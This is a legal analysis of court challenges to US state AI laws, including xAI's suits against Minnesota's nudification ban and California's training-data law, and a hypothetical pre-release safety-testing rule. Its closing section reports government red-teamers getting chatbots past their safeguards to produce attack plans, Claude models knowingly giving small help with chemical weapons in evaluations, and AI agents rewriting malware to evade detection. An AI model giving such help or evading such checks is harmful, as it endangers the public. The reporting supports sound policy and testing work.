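California's AB 2839 prohibited people from maliciously distributing deceptive digital content about candidates in the 120 days before an election. It allowed satire only with a label, in letters so large that the label would have filled the whole screen in a video by Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies. Kohls sued on the day the governor signed the law. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted political speech based on its content, and he blocked most of it in October 2024. He pointed to less restrictive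 options, since people could answer a fake video with more speech and its victims could already sue for defamation. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025.

A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such videos. Mendez struck it down too, but under Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, so he did not need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

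Minnesota made it a crime to share a deepfake of a candidate shortly before an election without the candidate's consent and with intent to influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law and asked for a preliminary injunction. A judge deciding whether to grant one considers whether the challenger will probably win, whether the challenger will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, which side an injunction would hurt more, and what the public interest requires. Harm is irreparable if money could not make up for it later. A judge can deny the injunction because the challenger has not shown such harm, without addressing the First Amendment.

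That is largely what happened in Minnesota. The state's definition covered only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, so Kohls's parodies were legal and he lacked standing. Franson had waited too long to sue. The plaintiffs could have sued on the day the state enacted the law, according to a summary of the decision in *Order* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued in a later case. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, affirmed in 2026.

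Minnesota's law carries criminal penalties for political speech, so it is not clearly milder than California's. It survived because of who sued and when, so its survival is poor evidence that it is constitutional. Elon Musk's X filed its own suit against the law in April 2025. Reuters' *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025) reports that X objected that the law replaced platforms' judgment about content with the state's and exposed them to criminal liability if they judged wrongly.

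### Minnesota's nudification ban

Another of Musk's companies, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and an image tool called Grok Imagine. In May 2026 Minnesota enacted House File 1606, which bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. Nudifying means altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that the original did not. The law applies only if the result is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the intimate part is that person's. It exempts pictures that a human makes with substantial technical or artistic skill.

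The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this, and victims can sue for damages. Liability is strict, so a company can be liable even if it did not know about the image and had tried to prevent it. One of 198 legislators voted against the bill.

Legislators had substantial evidence of harm. Three women testified that a man they had all known and trusted for years had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of other women. An organization that helps victims of sexual violence submitted a study of an AI image editor on a prominent social media site. The study estimated that users had made about 3 million realistic sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

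xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others without their consent. But it argued that the law was content-based and had to pass strict scrutiny, because the law applied to images according to what they showed. xAI also called the law overbroad, meaning that too much of what it prohibits is protected speech. The law made no exception for images with political, medical or artistic value, or for people who agreed to the alteration. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages On* describes one of the company's examples, an AI picture of two politicians, J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.

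xAI argued that milder laws already dealt with the problem. Minnesota had a statute on sexual deepfakes, and the federal Take It Down Act requires websites to have a process for removing such images. The company added that it prohibited users from nudifying real people and suspended those who did.

Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison replied on August 14 in his office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He argued that xAI had no speech of its own at stake, because users make the images, and that the company could not sue on behalf of users whose conduct it claimed to forbid. If the First Amendment did apply, he wanted the court to use intermediate scrutiny. He argued that the law regulated conduct, namely whether a company could offer a tool with a certain feature. He cited *Corley* (the DVD case) and a 2026 appeals court decision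 that he described as treating computer code for 3D-printed guns as not expressive. He also cited *Ward* for the rule that Minnesota did not have to choose the least restrictive alternative.

### Is the ban content-neutral?

xAI has the better argument about the law's text. If a user asks Grok to add a winter coat to a neighbor's photograph, the law does not apply. If the user asks it to take off the neighbor's shirt, the law may apply. The tool and the neighbor are the same in both cases, and only the content of the picture differs. The law also depends on what a reasonable viewer would believe about the picture.

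Ellison relied on Kennedy's statement in *Ward* that the government's purpose is the controlling consideration, but *Reed* limited that statement to rules with neutral text. The comparison with *Corley* is also imperfect because the DVD program unlocked a disc regardless of the film on it, while a nudification tool performs the banned function only when it produces a particular kind of picture.

The rules on unprotected speech give the state better support. The First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children or obscene images, so many applications of the law are valid whatever the level of scrutiny. To win a facial challenge, xAI has to show that the law's invalid applications are substantial compared with its valid ones. Ellison pointed out that xAI had reported more than 70,000 cases to a center for missing and exploited children in 2026 but gave no comparable figure for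 protected images. He also counted fake sexual images of adults who had not consented as unprotected, citing a 2020 Minnesota Supreme Court decision. That argument is weaker, because the court upheld the state's law against sharing such images under strict scrutiny instead of declaring the images unprotected.

Ellison gave two answers on satire that do not fit together very well. He said the law exempts satire entirely because nobody would believe it, but he also said that a user who wants a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman could make it in Photoshop. If the law exempts satire, the user would not need Photoshop, because the picture would already be exempt. The difference matters for the sumo picture, because a viewer may know that the match never happened and still not know whether the bare chests are real.

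### Would milder laws have worked?

Ellison's tailoring argument relied on *Ward* and *TikTok* and did not cite *McCullen*, which would require the state to show that measures burdening much less speech would fail. He still offered much of the explanation that *McCullen* requires. Removal laws help only after someone has found the image, and some images circulate where the police can hardly reach them. Criminal laws require an identifiable offender within the state's jurisdiction, but more than half of victims do not know who made the images. Millions of images appeared while these laws were already in force. Ellison also argued that a law against sharing comes too late because the harm begins when a tool makes the image.

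The state had a much better record here than Massachusetts had in *McCullen*. It had tried other laws and could explain why offenders escaped them, just as Tennessee could explain why voter intimidation near the polls might go unnoticed.

The alternative that creates difficulty for Minnesota's case is a law like Texas's, which is aimed at the same companies but requires some knowledge or fault. According to the Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*, a website or app owner in Texas is liable if it knew that the person had not consented, or if it did not take the image down promptly when told about it. Such a law would burden lawful image editing less, because a company would not have to disable every feature that a clever user might abuse.

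Ellison defended strict liability only briefly, saying that xAI knew how to identify illegal uses and had failed to stop them. That supports holding xAI liable, but it would also justify a law that covered only companies that knew of the problem and did too little. The state could also argue that a user who makes a fake picture for himself will not report it, so a company could often truthfully say that it did not know. If Minnesota can support that with evidence, it has a reasonable case under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, it would also have to show that a duty to take reasonable precautions would not be enough, which would be harder.

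Ellison argued that the ban would pass even strict scrutiny because it blocks one feature and leaves the rest of the tool alone. xAI had said it could disable the feature selectively. That shows the ban is narrower than a ban on image editors, but not that it is the least restrictive law that would work.

### The rulings on the ban

No ruling so far has addressed these arguments. xAI asked for an emergency order on July 29. Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31 because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He cited the election-deepfake case to support his point that such a delay suggests the harm is not immediate. The ban took effect the next day.

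A December 2025 executive order called for a task force to challenge state laws that the administration considers "onerous" for AI (Alston & Bird, 2026). On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement in xAI's case. The department took no position on the injunction, but it argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026).

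Frank held a hearing on August 19 and denied the preliminary injunction on September 4. Passages quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) show that he again relied on delay, reasoning that xAI would have sued sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State." eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* adds that he considered changes xAI had already made to Grok in Minnesota when assessing harm.

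The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

Frank may have given the delay too much weight. In 1976 a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm, and many judges treat a likely violation as nearly enough for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit is stricter. Ellison cited another of its 2026 decisions, which reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed harm from a probable speech violation without examining the harm separately. Frank therefore had good authority for asking about harm first. But a company that sues late may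 still lose the ability to offer lawful features once the law takes effect, and its delay does not reduce that loss.

xAI appealed on the day of Frank's decision. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction that stops Minnesota from enforcing the ban while the appeal continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Minnesota had therefore been able to enforce the law for about two months. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites a CBS report.

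Courts normally consider a challenger's chance of success and its risk of harm before they grant such an injunction. Given the Eighth Circuit's precedents, its judges presumably disagreed with Frank about harm and probably thought xAI had at least a serious First Amendment argument. But they gave no reasons, so the order is weak evidence about which level of scrutiny applies. They may have considered the law content-based, objected to strict liability, or only wanted to keep things as they were until they could study the case.

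The appeal was still pending in early November, and no decision had been reported by early December. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the appeal may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before a state can hold an AI company liable. The court could rule for xAI on that ground by relying on *Smith v. California*, which involved a bookseller who did not know a book's obscene contents, and leave open whether a ban on an AI tool's feature regulates conduct or content. Such a ruling would endanger laws that make developers strictly liable for what their models generate, but it would hardly affect a duty to write a safety plan.

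### California's law on training data

xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013 is more relevant to frontier AI laws than the Minnesota case, because many of the duties in those laws require companies to publish something. AB 2013 requires the developer of a generative AI system available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop it. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the company claimed that the law compelled it to speak, took its property without compensation and was unconstitutionally vague.

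Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. Unlike Frank, he considered the First Amendment claim. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reports that he found xAI had not shown it was likely to succeed. Courts often apply strict scrutiny to compelled speech claims, but Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient one from *Zauderer*.

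*Central Hudson* requires a closer fit between the law and the state's interest than *Zauderer* does, but under either test the law would not automatically fail because a milder disclosure rule was possible. Bernal applied the more demanding test, which makes his ruling somewhat more useful to other states, because their disclosure laws may survive even if a court refuses to apply *Zauderer*.

The judge did not finally decide whether AB 2013 fits its purpose. At this stage he only had to predict who would win, and xAI may still produce evidence that the summaries tell consumers little or reveal valuable secrets to competitors. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings may learn a dataset's source and when the company collected it, but that the law does not expressly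 require a searchable list of works. California told the appeals court that the law serves the public's interest in transparency. A short summary serves that interest if the state defines it as general knowledge about AI systems, but the law may do too little if the interest is helping artists find their own work.

A federal court in New York reached a similar result when it dismissed a First Amendment challenge to a state law that requires businesses to tell customers clearly when they use personal data and an algorithm to set a price. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* describes the two rulings as signs of an emerging consensus that courts will review AI disclosure duties as commercial speech. But two trial court rulings are limited evidence of a consensus, and both laws require disclosure of simpler facts than those in a summary of catastrophic risk.

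xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief for California in July with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief, which argues that transparency laws can weaken large companies' monopoly on information about their systems. The institute is known for defending free speech, so its brief shows that people who worry about censorship do not all regard disclosure laws as a threat.

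On November 18 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal, and the court had published no decision by November 28. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify other transparency laws. If the Ninth Circuit held that strict scrutiny applies even to a required summary of datasets, SB 53's duty to publish safety plans would be at serious risk, because federal trial judges in California must follow that court. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, where judges could disagree. A victory for California would protect SB 53 less than a defeat would hurt it, since a company could still argue that risk assessments differ from facts about data.

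### Personalized feeds in California

In the challenges to California's SB 976, the judge never reached the question of which level of scrutiny to apply. The law restricts what it calls "addictive feeds," which select or rank other users' posts for a person based on information about that person. An online service may not give such a feed to someone it knows is a minor unless a parent consents. The service must also let parents limit their child's time on the feed, with a default limit of one hour a day.

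The industry group NetChoice challenged the law first. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not argue on behalf of individual members, because each company's feed works differently and a court would have to examine each one. The court also found that NetChoice had not shown that enough of the law's applications were unconstitutional to defeat the feed rules as a whole. Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately with evidence about their own feeds.

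The companies argued that a feed is like a newspaper's choice of articles. Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (August 5, 2026). Each company said that its feed conveyed a message like "we think you will find this interesting." Davila answered that nobody at the company decides what is interesting. A program predicts what will keep a person watching and shows it. If it shows someone a series of cat videos, for example, that has nothing to do with whether the company's directors like cats. The feed is therefore a "mirror" of the user's own interests.

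Davila distinguished personalized feeds from the companies' rules on what users may post. When a platform bans hate speech, its policy expresses a moral judgment made by people, and the Supreme Court has said that such choices can be expression. SB 976 does not restrict those choices. The companies replied that the same system both removes banned posts and personalizes the rest, and that their engineers make decisions throughout. Davila thought a court could separate the two steps. In his view, a feed does not become a message because humans decided that it should maximize users' engagement.

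That reasoning is fairly convincing about the companies' own speech but less convincing about their users. The companies also argued that minors have a right to receive the videos, most of which are protected speech. Davila answered that minors can still search for any video they want. Search limits the burden on them but does not remove it, because a teenager cannot search for a musician she has never heard of. A court that took this burden seriously would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, since the feed rules do not depend on a video's subject. California would then have to explain why milder protections would fail. The state could point to its evidence on sleep and depression, and the parental consent option would help it show that the burden was modest.

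Davila cautioned that the ruling was preliminary and that further evidence could change the result. For now, California may enforce the feed rules without having to satisfy any First Amendment test.

A state defending a rule on AI outputs could borrow Davila's argument that a company does not speak when it leaves the choice of words to a statistical prediction. The argument has limits, because it concerned feeds, which arrange posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes new text. A developer's written policy on what its model must refuse is also much more like a platform's ban on hate speech than like a statistical prediction. If a state replaced that policy with its own, the developer could cite the same ruling against the state.

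### Colorado, and the laws no court has tested

Colorado's AI Act requires companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and housing, to take steps against discrimination by their systems. According to *AI state legislation*, an unsigned online tracker, xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the act would force it to change Grok's answers about racial justice. If the act does require that, xAI's claim resembles a challenge to a rule on what a model must refuse, because the state would be deciding which answers the model may give on a subject. The tracker also reports that on April 27 a magistrate judge temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the act. A temporary order does not settle whether the act is constitutional or which level of scrutiny applies.

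Waiting to sue could hurt a developer's challenge to a catastrophic-risk mandate, though xAI's results differed by state. In California, the company sued three days before AB 2013 took effect and still got a ruling on its First Amendment claim, but in Minnesota it lost two requests for an injunction because of similar timing. Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer that sued in mid-December would have waited more than five months, about twice as long as xAI waited in Minnesota. The delay might not matter, because judges in Illinois do not have to follow the Eighth Circuit and many of the law's duties begin only in 2028. If it did matter, the state could enforce the law for months before any judge decided whether writing a safety plan is conduct or speech.

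## One testing rule judged under each standard

No court has reviewed a law that keeps a frontier model off the market until it passes a safety test. Suppose a state enacts one that bars developers from releasing a model until testers have tried and failed to use the model to help with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. A developer sues and proposes two milder laws. One would punish developers and users after a model has contributed to an attack. The other would require outside auditors to test each model and publish their findings, but would not let them stop a release.

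All the figures in this example are invented. They are averages the state expects, so 2.5 incidents per decade means five in twenty years.

| Option | Serious incidents per decade | Releases delayed per year |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 0 |
| Testing rule | 2 | 20 |
| Penalties after harm | 5 | 2 |
| Outside audits without a veto | 2.5 | 8 |

This section measures the burden on speech by counting delayed releases. The measure is crude because a week's delay matters much less than a year's. Lawyers would dispute whether the rule is content-neutral, so the section applies each test in turn.

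### The tests as conditions

Preventing mass death is an important enough aim for any of the tests, so the remaining question is how closely the rule fits that aim. This section uses I for incidents per decade, D for delayed releases per year, R for the testing rule, and A for any alternative.

- Under strict scrutiny, if D(A) is lower than D(R), then I(A) must be higher than I(R). In words, any measure that delays fewer releases must also prevent fewer incidents. A measure that delays 19 releases instead of 20 defeats the rule if it works equally well.
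- Under *Ward*, I(R) must be lower than I with no rule, and no substantial part of D(R) may be useless for preventing incidents.
- *McCullen* adds a condition to *Ward*. If D(A) is substantially lower than D(R), then I(A) must be higher than the state's aim allows.

The rule probably also meets the requirement to leave open other good ways to reach an audience, since a developer could keep selling its older models and publish research about the new one.

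### Strict scrutiny

Penalties after harm would delay only two releases a year, but they would leave five incidents per decade instead of two. They therefore do not defeat the rule, even under strict scrutiny, because the least-restrictive-means requirement does not force a state to accept more deaths in exchange for more speech. The state would have to prove that penalties work less well, which is plausible because a fine comes after people have died, a terrorist may not care about prison, and a small developer could not pay for the damage from a disaster.

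Audits are a greater threat to the state's case. If a judge took the figures as exact, audits would also be less effective than the rule, and the rule would survive. But nobody could know that the true numbers were 2 and 2.5. If incidents happened independently and at random, about half the time a decade under audits would have no more incidents than a decade under the testing rule. It would take more than a thousand years of counting incidents to show reliably which measure worked better. Because the state has the burden of proof, a judge who thinks the evidence cannot show which is more effective should rule for the developer.

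The developer could also propose audits and penalties together. A company that ignored an auditor's warning would then risk a large fine if its model helped someone carry out an attack, so it might take the warning nearly as seriously as a veto. The state would have to prove that this combination was also less effective.

### *Ward*

The testing rule cuts incidents from ten to two, so it easily meets *Ward*'s condition on effectiveness. Its condition on useless burdens depends on how many of the 20 delays do any good, which the table doesn't show. Suppose testers find a dangerous capability in 12 of the delayed models and the developers fix it before release, while the other eight pass unchanged.

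A developer could argue that those eight delays were wasted, citing a remark that the Supreme Court quoted in *Ward* from an earlier case, that a complete ban is narrowly tailored only if each activity it covers is "an appropriately targeted evil." The state would answer that nobody could tell which models were dangerous until the tests were over, just as an airport has to screen passengers who carry no weapons. That is a good answer for the time the tests take, but not for months that a model spends in a queue because the state hired too few testers, since that wait prevents no harm.

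Salib and colleagues think that more extreme cases of poor fit might fail even intermediate scrutiny, such as officials rejecting every developer's safety certification without reading it or deliberately setting a standard that no model could meet. But they do not think a rule is invalid merely because it keeps some models off the market.

Without a defect of this kind, a court would probably uphold the testing rule under *Ward*. It would hardly matter how well audits work or how much delay the last improvement requires. Compared with audits, the rule delays 12 more releases a year, or 120 per decade, to prevent half an incident per decade, which is 240 delayed releases for each incident prevented. Justice Marshall would have asked whether the gain justified the delays, but Justice Kennedy left that choice to the government. With mass casualties at stake, a reasonable legislature could accept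 this much delay. A court that followed *Paxton* closely would end its analysis here and uphold the law.

### *McCullen* and the state's aim

Penalties and audits would both delay substantially fewer releases than the rule, so under *McCullen* the state has to show that each would fail to achieve its aim. If the state wants fewer than three serious incidents per decade, audits are enough and the rule is invalid. The rule survives if the state wants the fewest incidents possible, because audits would not achieve that. Penalties fail under either aim because they leave five incidents.

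Chief Justice Roberts did not settle in *McCullen* how well an alternative has to work, so the case can be read either way. Audits are an adequate alternative if they only have to be capable of serving the state's interests, but not if they must work just as well as the testing rule.

The state would say that it wants the fewest incidents possible. *Ward* supports this argument by leaving that choice to the government. Roberts also objected to Massachusetts choosing the easier method, and that objection does not apply to a state that chooses the safer one.

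The developer can reply that this aim would make *McCullen* meaningless. Massachusetts could have said that it wanted the fewest blocked doorways possible and that only a painted line would achieve this. The Supreme Court described the state's aims in general terms and did not let the state win by demanding the maximum of each. Besides, a state that wanted the fewest incidents possible would ban frontier models. The legislature accepted some danger in return for the benefits of new models when it allowed releases after a test, so a judge can fairly ask why it accepted two incidents but not 2.5.

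The developer's reply is strong if the state first describes its aim in its lawyers' brief. It is weaker if legislators considered audits before they voted and explained why a small reduction in the danger was worth many delays. They might have heard, for example, that a single engineered virus could kill millions of people, in which case preventing another half an incident per decade would matter a great deal.

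The state might avoid the problem by making the tests quick. If most of the 20 delays lasted only a few days, a court could treat the burden as light and excuse the state from rebutting alternatives, as the Third Circuit excused Pittsburgh.

### When the choice of test changes the result

Small changes to the figures can determine whether the choice of test affects the outcome. In each row of this table, only the figures mentioned change.

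| Change | Strict scrutiny | *Ward* without *McCullen* | *McCullen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doubtful, because of audits | Probably upheld | Depends on the aim |
| Audits leave 6 incidents | Upheld | Upheld | Upheld |
| Audits and penalties together leave 1.8 incidents and delay 9 releases | Struck down | Upheld | Struck down |
| Audits leave 2 incidents but delay 19 releases | Struck down | Upheld | Upheld |
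| A shortage of testers causes 16 of the rule's 20 delays | Struck down | Struck down | Struck down |
| The testing rule leaves 10 incidents | Struck down | Struck down | Struck down |

The state wins under any test if it can prove that audits leave six incidents, because every milder measure is then clearly worse than the rule. It loses under any test if the rule prevents nothing, or if most of the delay comes from a queue that the state could clear by hiring people.

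The choice of standard matters when a milder measure works about as well as the rule. If that measure also burdens much less speech, the state wins only if the court finds the law content-neutral and applies *Ward* without *McCullen*. If the measure burdens only slightly less speech, the outcome depends on whether the law is content-neutral, because a difference of one delayed release matters only under strict scrutiny.

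The state also has to be right about how well its own rule works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, warns that a general model combined with specialized biological software may have capabilities that testers would miss if they examined either one alone. Suppose the state tests only the model, misses some of these dangers, and has three incidents per decade instead of two. Audits would then prevent more incidents than the rule while delaying fewer releases, unless the auditors made the same mistake. The rule would fail strict scrutiny and *McCullen*, but it would still meet *Ward*'s conditions because three incidents are fewer than ten.

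### What the state would need in its record

To satisfy *McCullen*, the state should first use the laws it already has. It could investigate late incident reports, fine a company that broke its own safety plan, or ask a judge for an order against one careless developer, and it should keep records of the results. A state that had never enforced its transparency law against an AI developer would be in the same weak position as Massachusetts, which could not cite a recent prosecution.

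The most obvious alternative, outside audits, has no track record yet. The audit duty in Illinois does not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A state that enacted a testing rule in 2027 would have no Illinois results to show that audits fall short, and would have to explain why it could not wait for them. Even when those results arrived, they would be imperfect evidence, because the Illinois auditors check whether a developer complied with the law, while the auditors in the example test the model itself.

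The state must also consider other states' methods. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as largely harmonized and, in effect, a national standard. AEI calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A state that banned releasing models until they were tested would therefore look like an outlier, as Massachusetts did with its fixed zones.

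The existing laws could also help the state, because any serious danger that remains after developers comply with them is one that transparency has not removed. But they change the comparison that *Ward* requires. The baseline would now be the transparency laws without the testing rule. If those laws had already reduced incidents from ten to six, only the further reduction from six to two would count as a benefit of the testing rule.

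The best evidence would compare audits and tests directly. If auditors warned developers about ten dangerous models and the developers released three of them without fixing the problem, the state could show that the auditors' lack of a veto mattered. If the developers fixed all ten, the state would have a hard time explaining why auditors needed a veto. The state could also give its testers some models with deliberately weakened safeguards and count how many they caught.

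There is already some evidence that tests can find this kind of danger. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that new evaluations by Anthropic found two Claude models knowingly giving small amounts of help with chemical weapon development in certain settings where they were operating a computer. A developer would point out that Anthropic ran these evaluations itself and published the result, and that audits without a veto are meant to achieve the same thing.

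A sufficient record would therefore contain the legislature's own explanation of its aim, evidence of how the existing laws had worked, a comparison with audits, and a reason to expect the tests to catch what audits miss.

### Proving a harm that has not happened

A court could not sensibly require a state to wait for a mass-casualty attack before trying to prevent one. Under *Turner*, the state can ask the court to accept reasonable predictions based on substantial evidence. The state is more likely to succeed if it separates what experts can measure now from what they can only guess.

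Suppose the example's forecast assumes 100 serious attempts per decade to use AI for a mass-casualty attack. Ten succeed with no rule, five with penalties, 2.5 with audits and two with the testing rule. The number of attempts is largely a guess. If the true number is 50, and the laws do not affect how many people try, the expected incidents fall to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 1.

The testing rule still prevents more incidents than audits do, so the mistake does not affect a state that wants the fewest incidents possible. But a state that wanted fewer than three would now lose to penalties as well as audits. If the true number of attempts is 200, the testing rule leaves four incidents and misses the target. A fixed target therefore makes the state's case depend on the part of the forecast it knows least about. The state should focus its evidence on how well each measure stops an attempt, and ask for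 deference mainly on how many attempts to expect.

A developer has good arguments against relying on *Turner* at all. A state may get less deference than Congress did, and even Congress had to produce more evidence before it won. Cable companies make business decisions every day, so experts can study how they behave, but there is no comparable record of mass-casualty attacks with AI. A legislature can also justify almost any restriction by predicting a large enough disaster. If judges accept the prediction because it is hard to disprove, a state with little evidence may do better in court than one with a lot.

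These arguments are persuasive against a forecast that rests only on alarm. They are less persuasive if the state has run experiments on the models, because a judge can examine the method and the developer can present its own results. A court can defer to a legislature's judgment that audits would not be enough, but only if the legislature considered audits and made that judgment.

### Evidence from 2026

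A state could cite several events from 2026, although none was a mass-casualty attack with a weapon that an AI model had helped make.

In the spring, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the chatbots produced plans for a vehicle bomb designed to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid with a drone or firearms. Each took less than 12 hours. The requests triggered the companies' safeguards every time, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

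This is good evidence that voluntary safeguards were not enough, and it suggests that a tester can find the weakness before a criminal does. But it does not show that a chatbot can help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon, which is harder than making a bomb. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new and that the chatbots saved time by combining it in hours instead of weeks or months. A law with an exception for publicly available information, like Illinois's, might not even cover such plans.

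The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. Google replied that the investigators had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful material by lying about a request's purpose.

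In September, Anthropic reported blocking a request for Claude's help in writing a grant application. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, the proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, and focused on how easily the virus spreads and how well it evades the immune system. The request was one of five biological cases in the company's report. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI* adds that Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

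The case shows that people ask AI models for help with research that could make a virus more dangerous, but not that this person wanted a weapon. Someone applying for scientific funding may well have been an ordinary scientist. A developer could also cite the case against the state, because the company's own safeguards worked and no law had required it to test the model before release. The state could answer that the report covers only the misuse one company noticed.

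The same report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a hacking operation that did cause harm. A group whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until they went undetected. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

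Of the three examples, this one best shows why penalties after harm may fail. An American state is unlikely to catch a foreign spy, so the threat of prison would do little to deter one. But the state could fine the developer, and the case does not show that fines would be ineffective. The case also concerns hacking, so a test for help with mass-casualty weapons would not have kept the model off the market. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. The state could use the case to support a rule about hacking tools, but it would need other evidence for the weapons test.
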